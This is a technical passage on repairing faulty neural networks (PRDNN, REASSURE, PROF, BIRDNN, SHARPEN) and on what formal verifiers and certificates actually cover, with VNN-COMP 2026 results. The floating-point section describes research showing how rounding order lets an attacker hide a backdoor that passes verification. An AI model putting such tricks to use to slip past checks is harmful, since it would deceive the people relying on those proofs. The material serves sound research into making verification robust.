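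PRDNN's largest test used SqueezeNet, cut down to nine classes, and 752 photographs that image networks commonly misclassify. The tool repaired seven of the ten layers, proved that two could not be repaired in this way, and ran out of time on one. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points in two fine-tuning runs.

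The researchers picked the best layer using the same 500 or so photographs on which they measured this loss, which makes PRDNN look slightly better than it is. Repairing that layer took eight and a half minutes, while the fine-tuning runs took about one and a half and two and a half hours. But trying all ten layers in turn to find the best one took PRDNN over four hours.

### From listed inputs to whole regions

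A ReLU network's output is linear over any set of inputs that share one pattern of on and off units. Such a set is called a linear region, and it has flat sides and corners. If the allowed outputs also form a flat-sided set, the network is right throughout a linear region whenever it is right at every corner.

Suppose the tiny network's output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The second unit switches on at x = 1, so the output follows one straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5, and checking the ends of each line is enough. PRDNN checks x = 1 twice because the repaired output might jump there. Setting a = −0.2 and changing nothing else gives −0.4 and −0.8 at the ends of the first line, and −0.8 and −0.7 at the ends of the second, so the output is now within bounds for every x in the range. This works because the repair does not move the point where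 the second unit switches on.

The difficulty is that the number of corners grows quickly with the dimension of the region. For a network with m hidden units and a region with n dimensions, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of linear regions to grow roughly as mⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so this estimate gives 90,000 linear regions for a two-dimensional slice and about 2.4 trillion for the full five-dimensional input. The software they used to find linear regions could handle only lines and two-dimensional slices.

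For 100 of the lines from clear to foggy digits described earlier, PRDNN proved that the repaired network was right at every point.

| Network | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Accuracy on unseen foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 19.5% | – |
| PRDNN, second layer | 2.4 points | 62.4% | 11 minutes |
| PRDNN, third layer | 5.9 points | 65.5% | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, faster learning | 31.4 points | 57.2% | 3 seconds |
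| Fine-tuning, slower learning | 3.2 points | 79.5% | 2 seconds |

After a repair with a proof covering 100 lines, the network still got more than a third of unseen foggy digits wrong. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings gave no proof, but it did considerably better on the foggy digits and lost about as much accuracy on clear ones. It did badly with poor settings and failed altogether in another run. Repair by linear programming doesn't require choosing these settings.

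For ACAS Xu, the researchers repaired property φ₈ on ten two-dimensional slices of network N₂,₉. φ₈ allows either of two pieces of advice, but a linear programme can't express that choice, so at each corner they required whichever of the two the network already scored higher. This requirement is stricter than φ₈. The method could repair only the last layer, which took 21 seconds. The repaired network was correct throughout all ten slices and kept its correct answers on 5,466 other inputs. But of 5,466 known violations of φ₈ outside the slices, 290 remained.

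Fine-tuning left only 216 of these violations, but it made 650 of the 5,466 correct answers wrong and had not finished after 78 minutes. So PRDNN had much smaller side effects here. However, its proof covers very little of the input space, because the ten flat slices it applies to have no volume in five dimensions. A random input would almost never land on one.

### A separate patch for each faulty linear region

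REASSURE, Fu and Li's tool, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small extra network, a patch, for each linear region that contains a failure. It works as follows:

1. Find the linear region A around a failing input.
2. Calculate the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the output right everywhere in A. This is also a linear programme.
3. Build a "support" network g(x) that equals 1 in A and falls to 0 just outside it. A number γ sets how steeply it falls.
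4. Combine the two into a patch and add its output to that of the original network.

The patch is

h(x) = max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets, ignoring its sign. Inside A, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch equals p(x). Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the patch does nothing.

Suppose a network computes 4·max(0, x − 0.5) for x from 0 to 1, and its output must not exceed 1. The output reaches 2 at x = 1, so the linear region from 0.5 to 1 is faulty. One correction of the smallest possible size is p(x) = −2(x − 0.5), which halves the slope. With K = 1 and γ = 10, the support falls from 1 at x = 0.5 to 0 at x = 0.4. The repaired network outputs 1 at x = 1, which is allowed, and still outputs 0 at x = 0.45. But because the patch applies to the whole linear region, the output at x = 0.75 also changes, from 1 to 0.5,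 although 1 was already allowed.

Fu and Li prove several things about such patches, provided γ is large enough:

- The repaired network meets the specification throughout every patched region.
- Its output is exactly the same as before in every linear region that does not touch a patched one.
- A neighbouring region that met the specification before still meets it, although some outputs there may change slightly.
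- A new patch cannot make an earlier patched region wrong again.

The last of these directly addresses the problem of later fixes undoing earlier ones, and neither ordinary retraining nor PRDNN offers it. However, the theorems guarantee only that a large enough γ exists. Fu and Li leave finding a minimum value to future work, so developers who pick a γ should still check the result.

In Fu and Li's own tests, REASSURE had much smaller side effects than the other methods. The table shows accuracy after each method repaired the same failures. The aircraft network is a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs, and its accuracy was measured on training data. PRDNN's result for this network is from repairing the first layer, which worked better than repairing the last.

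| Method | Digits, 100 images | Photographs, 50 images | Aircraft advice, 87 linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 98.0% | 83.1% | 97.9% |
| REASSURE | 99.0% | 81.3% | 97.8% |
| PRDNN | 96.1% | 68.9% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 66.9% | – |
| Retraining with the original data | 99.0% | 82.1% | – |

Retraining did as well as REASSURE on digits and slightly better on photographs, although it corrected only 48 of the 50 failing photographs. But it needs the original training data, which developers may not have.

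The aircraft test also used a mirror-image specification to check whether repairing the network's advice for intruders from the left, where it should advise a strong right turn, damaged its advice for intruders from the right. REASSURE broke none of the 79 linear regions that had been correct. PRDNN also broke none when it repaired all 87 faulty regions by changing the first layer, but it broke 66% when it repaired them by changing the last layer.

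### When a fault spans very many linear regions

The digit results are weaker evidence about faults than they appear. The 100 failures came from the test set of 10,000 images, and patching them raised accuracy on that set by 1 percentage point, or 100 images. With 10, 20 and 50 patches, accuracy rose by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points, so each patch corrected its own image and, on balance, no others. Retraining with 20 failures raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or 40 images, so it also corrected about 20 others.

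REASSURE is designed to leave a network's outputs unchanged far from its patches, and a theorem guarantees this for wrong outputs as well as right ones. If a fault causes failures in 1,000 linear regions and testers have found only 50 of them, patching those 50 leaves the other 950 failing, except perhaps in thin strips next to a patch. The proof that the whole network meets the specification assumes that REASSURE has patched every faulty region. For the aircraft network, the researchers could list all 87 faulty regions because the network has only three inputs and 125 hidden units.

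In PRDNN's experiment with foggy digits, the image network's 100 lines had 16,024 corner points, two for each straight piece, so each line crossed about 80 linear regions on average. Patching the faulty part of one line could take dozens of patches, and the next foggy digit would need its own patches. The digit network that Fu and Li repaired has 512 hidden units, so there are up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, patterns of on and off units. Most of these patterns never occur, but nobody could list all the ones that do.

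Faulty linear regions also tend to be next to each other. Within a linear region, the worst violation of the specification is always at a corner. Neighbouring regions share that corner and have the same output there, so they also violate the specification near it. The only exceptions are corners at the edge of the inputs that the specification covers.

Every patch makes the network larger. The aircraft network started with about 3,000 weights, and each patch added 66 on average, so 87 patches added about 5,700. PRDNN adds 3,000 however many regions it repairs, so it adds fewer weights than patching does beyond about 45 patches. For photographs, patches that start from the input would have added around 500 million weights to a network that had 60 million.

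Fu and Li therefore attached those patches to a late layer, which reduced the number of added weights to about 500,000. A late layer responds to features of an image more than to individual pixels, so a patch there may also correct other images with similar features. But the locality guarantee then applies to those features, so a patch meant for one photograph can change the answer for another that looks quite different but has similar features. Majd and colleagues also doubt whether the method can handle inputs with many dimensions.

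### Bounding a region instead of dividing it up

A tool can prove something about a region without listing its linear regions by calculating limits on the network's outputs. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) use this approach in PROF, a tool they describe in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks classify records about people, for example by whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They consider a network unfair to a person if changing only a protected attribute, such as age or race, changes its answer.

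PROF starts with 100 records. For each one, the region to repair contains all the records that differ from it only in protected attributes. In some tests the region also allows small differences in one other attribute, such as an extra hour of work per week. The repair has three steps:

1. Calculate a range for every unit in the last hidden layer that is wide enough for all inputs in the region.
2. Use gradient descent to narrow these ranges while preserving accuracy on a small set of training data.
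3. Calculate more precise limits, then find the smallest change to the last layer that gives every input in each region the same answer.

In the third step, the solver also chooses which of the two answers each region gets. The proof guarantees that the answer is consistent, but not that it is right.

Precise limits matter because loose ones force unnecessary changes. In an example by Ma and colleagues, the output is 1 − 0.1·(h₁ + h₂), and it must not fall below zero. The hidden values are

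h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each hidden value can reach 14, so simple ranges allow a sum of 28. But whatever x₂ adds to one it takes from the other, and the sum can never exceed 16. A weight of 1/16, about 0.063, would therefore be low enough. A repair based on simple ranges has to cut it from 0.1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. PROF keeps track of how the hidden values depend on the inputs, which limits the sum to 19.6 and allows a weight of 0.051.

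The researchers tested PROF on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from four datasets. On average, the networks were unfair in about 9 of the 100 regions before repair and in none afterwards, as the proof guarantees. In the full datasets, the share of records that the networks treated unfairly fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. The best competing method, which gives no proof, reduced it to 3.02%.

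PROF reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points and took 18 seconds on average. Ordinary fine-tuning, using records with the protected attribute flipped, reduced accuracy by 1.81 points and took about a second, but the network still treated 4.13% of records unfairly.

In this case the repair also worked for most inputs the proof doesn't cover, probably because step 2 changes how the network processes every record. But the network repaired for race on a dataset of 48,842 people still treated 1.48% of them unfairly, or about 720 people. The four search programs also still found between 5% and 16% as many unfair cases on average as before the repair, and on that same network one of them found 74% as many.

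### Rarely wrong under a distribution

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, give up proof and rely on sampling. Their tool, BIRDNN, draws random inputs from the parts of the input space where a network violates its specification, and sorts them into failures and right answers. It then repairs the network in one of two ways:

- **Retraining:** BIRDNN gives each failing input a new target output, the average of the nearest right outputs. If that average would itself violate the specification, it uses the single nearest right output. It then retrains the network on these targets.
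- **Changing a few units:** BIRDNN compares each unit's activity on failures and on right answers and picks the units that differ most, ten in the main test. A search program then adjusts their weights.

Because the targets come from the network's own right answers, nobody has to label the failures by hand.

Liang and colleagues describe the result as "probably approximated correct". Let q be the share of sampled inputs that the network originally got right, u the share of failures that the repair corrects, and v the share of right answers that it breaks. For a large sample, the repaired network is right with probability

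q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

If q = 0.9, u = 0.95 and v = 0.01, this is 0.891 + 0.095 = 0.986. The formula describes average accuracy after repair. It contains neither the error limit ε nor the confidence 1 − δ that a probabilistic guarantee needs. For the size of the sample, Liang and colleagues point to known results such as the Chernoff bound. In a common form, this says that a measured share lies within t of the true share, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

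N = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, N is 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400. For a tenth of a point, it is about 1.84 million. The samples must be new, as in any test after a repair.

BIRDNN's tests used new samples. On three ACAS Xu networks, the second method corrected all 10,000 new failures and left all 10,000 right answers correct, in about 17 seconds per network. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the 3/N rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 3,300 on the share of old failures that remain.

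One of the three was N₂,₉, on which PRDNN had left 290 of 5,466 violations. The tests used different samples, but they suggest that a method that gives no proof can remove more of a fault than a method that gives one. But the bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the researchers drew them, and real encounters between aircraft may be distributed differently.

Liang and colleagues also compared BIRDNN, their retraining method, with Veritex, a tool that repairs networks provably by calculating their exact outputs over a region. Repairing the network N₂,₉ took Veritex 36 minutes and BIRDNN about a minute and a half. The extra time gave Veritex's repair a proof, but the test could not show this advantage because both repaired networks were right on all 5,000 test inputs.

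### A bound that depends on the number of weights

It is possible to get a probability bound from the same samples that shaped the repair, but only under strict conditions. Campi and Garatti (2008) proved the main result in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. Their approach is known as scenario optimisation. Suppose someone chooses d adjustable numbers to minimise a cost, subject to one requirement for each of N randomly drawn inputs. Let V be the probability that a new input violates its requirement. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs, then

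Pr[V > ε] ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of N. With a single adjustable number, the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, which is the formula behind the 3/N rule. With more, the required sample grows almost in proportion to d. For a 1% bound at 95% confidence:

| Adjustable weights | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
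| 10 | about 1,570 |
| 255 (last layer of an ACAS Xu network) | about 28,000 |
| 13,350 (whole ACAS Xu network) | about 1.35 million |
| 727,626 (SqueezeNet) | about 73 million |

The proof works because at most d of the sampled requirements determine the solution to a convex problem. Removing any of the others leaves the solution unchanged, so a new input is unlikely to change it either. PRDNN's calculation for listed inputs is convex, so the bound could apply to it if developers drew the inputs at random and chose the layer beforehand. The bound would not apply to a list containing only failures that testers had searched for, unless the claim was limited to failures found in the same way.

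Retraining a whole network is not a convex problem. Mixing two good sets of weights can give a bad one, and removing a single example may greatly change the result of training, so there is no such limit on how many examples matter. The last two rows of the table therefore show only what the formula would require if it applied. Large networks also often have more weights than developers have examples. If someone used 752 images to adjust 727,626 weights, the right-hand side of the formula would equal 1, so the formula would give no guarantee.

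Testing the repaired network on fresh samples requires far fewer samples than scenario optimisation. If the network passes 299 new random tests without a failure, its developers can claim the same 1% bound, however many weights it has. Scenario optimisation is mainly useful when new samples are hard to get and the repair changes only a few parameters.

### Aiming at a threshold

SHARPEN, the tool by Sun and colleagues, aims for a failure rate below a chosen threshold. If f′ is the repaired network, the two conditions are

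V(f′) ≤ τ and accuracy(f′) ≥ accuracy(f) − ε_acc

V measures the fault, τ is the highest acceptable value of V, and ε_acc is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. For a network with a hidden trigger, V is the share of test images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. SHARPEN estimates how much each layer and then each unit contributes to the wrong answers, and a search program adjusts the units with the highest estimates. The repair needs no gradients, so it does not depend on a particular kind of unit.

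Sun and colleagues argue that repair methods that give proofs often scale poorly to larger networks. They report that their tool scored better overall than earlier ones, by up to 10.56% for removing triggers, 5.78% for resisting attacks and 11.82% for reducing unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%.

Meeting a threshold on a test set is weaker than a probabilistic guarantee with the same threshold. If a repaired network fails on 10 of 1,000 new test images, its measured failure rate V is 1%, but the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 1.7%. For deliberate attacks, V also depends on the program that produced the test images, just as KataGo's results depended on the adversary it played.

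In the researchers' main example, SHARPEN finds faulty units by comparing the network that contains the trigger with a clean version of the same network. Developers who have a clean version could often use that instead, which further limits the method's practical value.

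## Verifiers: what a certificate for a repaired network covers

The value of a verifier's proof depends on whether the deployed network uses the same arithmetic as the proof and whether the specification covers the inputs that matter. Many networks are also too large for any verifier to check.

### How a verifier proves a property

Most leading verifiers for ReLU networks work roughly like this:

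1. Take the allowed range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range for every unit that is certain to contain all its possible values.
2. If the specification allows every value in the output range, the property holds.
3. If not, run the network on some inputs from the region, and stop if one is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, pick a unit that could be either on or off, treat the two possibilities as separate cases, and repeat the process for each.

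For example, take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 2:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

The specification requires y to be at most 2.5. Both x and 1 − x lie between −1 and 2, so each hidden unit has a range of 0 to 2, and adding these gives a range of 0 to 4 for y. This range is too loose, because h₁ reaches 2 only at x = 2 and h₂ only at x = −1. Splitting fixes the problem:

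| Case | x | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | Too loose |
| First unit off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Proved |
| First unit on | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | Too loose |
| Both units on | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Proved |
| First on, second off | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover every x. If the limit had been 1.5, running the network at x = 2 would have given a counterexample.

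Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Suppose the weighted sum z entering a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Ma and colleagues give a standard upper bound on the unit's output h:

h ≤ u / (u − l) · (z − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 2 for both units, so h₁ ≤ ⅔(x + 1) and h₂ ≤ ⅔(2 − x). When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 2, which proves the property without any splits.

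### What the hardness result implies

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method always decides quickly whether one exists. Such a method would also solve many other problems that seem equally hard. In the worst case, a verifier has to consider every combination of on and off units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

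The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the verifier could ignore many of the units. Their original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition for verifiers, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

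The competition also included 100 logic puzzles converted into networks by a construction inspired by Katz and colleagues' work. Four tools solved them all, although the puzzles had at most 100 variables.

Because of the hardness result, nobody can promise in advance that verifying a repaired network will finish in a reasonable time. A verifier can avoid a long search by answering "unknown", but then the repair has no proof.

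### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like the one above with splitting and uses a graphics processor for speed.

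The verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
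|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording doesn't change the class | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes don't alter the answer | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same, up to 1/255 per pixel | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same, at five sizes of change | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
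| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same, for one pixel up to all of them | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third of them involved tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the share falls to 91%. On the other hand, the researchers who supplied the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems had removed the easiest ones.

VGG-16 is a photograph classifier from 2014. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many. The kind of network also matters. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the table have only two or three layers because the researchers shrank them to make verification feasible. The winner still left 77 of 200 problems undecided. For the problems based on YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in images, the same researchers replaced the main part of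 the network with a much smaller one.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, although some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. A false proof is hard to catch when nobody knows of a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but those problems are a poor test for false proofs because the researchers had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

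The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proofs in a form another program can check. These checks would also be useful for tools written largely by AI, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that a verifier's bounds stay tight, which is called certified training. In one method, MTL-IBP, the loss for each training image is

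(1 − α) · (loss on an attacked copy) + α · (worst loss that the interval bounds allow)

The second term rewards weights for which even the crude ranges from the first example give the right answer. In principle, developers could retrain with this loss on their saved failures, then try to prove that the network is correct in a small region around each one.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported results for networks trained this way. They count a test image as certified if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves within 1,000 seconds that no allowed change to the image alters the classification.

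| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the loss in accuracy is at least 10 percentage points for tiny changes and nearly 40 for larger ones. The wide network may be no less robust than the normal one. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wide network's certified share would have been 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the normal network. The timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing across the study's six networks.

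**Randomised smoothing** avoids looking inside the network, so it can work with much larger ones. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the same answer with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the majority answer is the same for every image within a distance

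R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

Sampling gives a lower bound on p, whose exact value is unknown. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 3/N rule gives p ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, R is about 0.69. This certificate covers changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255, which moves the image a distance of 0.43, but not changing them all by 8/255, which moves it 1.74.

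This certificate covers every image within the distance, like a deterministic guarantee, but it can be false if the noise samples were unrepresentative. At 95% confidence, up to 500 of 10,000 certificates could be false on average, so users need a much higher confidence level. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so developers have to deploy the voting procedure, which runs the network many times for each answer. More noise increases R for a given p, but it also hides detail in the image, which lowers accuracy.

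### When the deployed network uses different arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about a network as if computers calculated with exact numbers. Computers actually round after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. Imagine a calculator that keeps three digits. It stores 1,000 + 1 as 1,000, so

(1,000 + 1) − 1,000 = 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 = 1

Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the same thing happens with a number such as 2⁵⁴, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

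In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around this sum to attack the verifier MIPVerify. In use, the network added the 1 last and got 1. MIPVerify passes the calculation to general-purpose optimisation software, which sets its own order of addition. That software got 0, so MIPVerify wrongly reported that the network put every input in the same class. The researchers tried 8,500 versions of the network with three optimisation programs, and the verifier was wrong every time.

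A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, but an attacker can spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, each weight needs to be only about 6.5. In tests, the trick still worked at least 92% of the time at 2⁵⁴ and every time with larger numbers. An attacker could use it to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, which would pass verification even though a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner would trigger behaviour the attacker had chosen.

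Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two small image networks in the usual way to resist attacks. They then searched for false certificates:

1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
2. They used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the answer.
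3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel value until the running network gave a different answer.

The researchers tried 32 images from each of two datasets and ran each network with five standard methods of calculation. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample that the verifier had ruled out. On CIFAR-10, they found counterexamples for 6 of 32 images with one method on a graphics processor and for 25 of 32 with another that was faster but less precise. Switching to faster software could therefore invalidate a network's certificate even if its weights stay the same.

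Jia and Rinard chose images right at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so such failures would be much rarer in ordinary use. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), which compares its attack with theirs, also found such failures for unaltered test images.

Better arithmetic in the verifier doesn't fully solve the problem. An attacker can build a network with a unit that calculates (2⁵⁴ + 1) − 2⁵⁴, which is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on a computer that rounds after the addition. Later layers can use the difference to swap two classes. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove the intended behaviour and miss the swap. Even if a verifier models one computer's rounding correctly, its result could still be wrong for another computer that adds in a different order.

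Repaired networks may be especially vulnerable to rounding errors, because methods that calculate the smallest possible repair often leave outputs exactly at the limit the specification allows. In the small PRDNN example, the repaired outputs were −0.8 and −0.2, each exactly at a limit, so an error in the last digit could violate the specification.

Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies:

- **Leave a margin.** Developers can prove a slightly stricter property than they need. This probably prevents most accidental failures, but it guarantees nothing unless someone has calculated how large the rounding errors can get.
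- **Use exact arithmetic.** The verifier and the deployed network would both have to use it, and it would probably be too slow.
- **Include rounding errors in the bounds.** Some verifiers already do this, but the proof then holds only for certain ways of running the network. Jia and Rinard want verifiers to state which ones.
- **Restrict the network to coarse numbers.** If weights and unit outputs can take only widely spaced values, the computer can round away every error. This can cost accuracy. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks had only binary weights and got 81.5% of German signs right, while two others that kept some ordinary weights got 95% to 96%. The all-binary network also had a different design and worked from smaller images, so the weights may not explain the whole gap.

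Zombori and colleagues found that very small random changes to the weights defeat their attack, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

The competition has had to deal with rounding too. Under its earlier rules, one tool could prove a property and another could submit a counterexample that narrowly missed the requirements, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with the same version of the software. A counterexample's input now has to meet the specification exactly, but its output can miss by up to 0.0001. In that case, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently on other software.

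### Writing down the right set of inputs

For a fault such as "fails to recognise a stopped school bus", the specification should cover every camera image of a stopped school bus, but nobody can define that set as a list of pixel ranges. A typical specification covers one photograph and allows each pixel to change by up to 2/255. If the bus is a metre further away, many pixels change by much more than that, so the proof doesn't cover the new image.

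One way to describe a more useful set is to use a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. If g is the generator, f is the network to verify, and Z is a range of settings, the verifier tries to prove that

for all z in Z, f(g(z)) ∈ A(z)

It treats the two networks as one large network with only a few inputs. In one set of competition problems, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires this estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12, and left one undecided. On another set, whose generator slants handwritten digits, it proved 64 of the 72 properties and found counterexamples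 to the other 8.

A generator of school-bus images might have settings for the distance and angle of the bus, the position of its stop arm, and the weather. But if none of the generator's training photographs shows a bus in fog, it may never produce such an image, and the proof would not cover that case. A generator can also produce images that no camera would record, so a counterexample might not correspond to any real failure.

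Simulators make the meaning of the settings clearer, but the ranges can be extremely small. The MetaRoom problems use detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a typical one covered camera movement of only a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre in a straight line would take 50,000 such proofs. The specification also gives each pixel its own range, so it includes many combinations of pixel values that no camera position could produce.

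The sentence classifiers, including one meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, have a similar problem. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier checked every point in the box, but many points correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

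Developers could use random sampling to estimate what fraction of real images a specification leaves out or gets wrong. Suppose they draw N real images at random, and all of them belong to the verified set and have the right answer in the specification. By the 3/N rule, they can be 95% confident that the specification leaves out or gets wrong at most 3/N of real images. The same bound then applies to the failure rate of any network that provably meets the specification. Testing the network directly on N images would give the same bound, but the check on the specification doesn't depend on the network's weights, so developers would only need to rerun the verifier after each round of retraining.

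It is hard to check whether a real photograph belongs to the set. A photograph almost never matches a generated image exactly, so the specification would also have to allow small pixel changes to every generated image. The verifier would then have to handle thousands of inputs instead of five.
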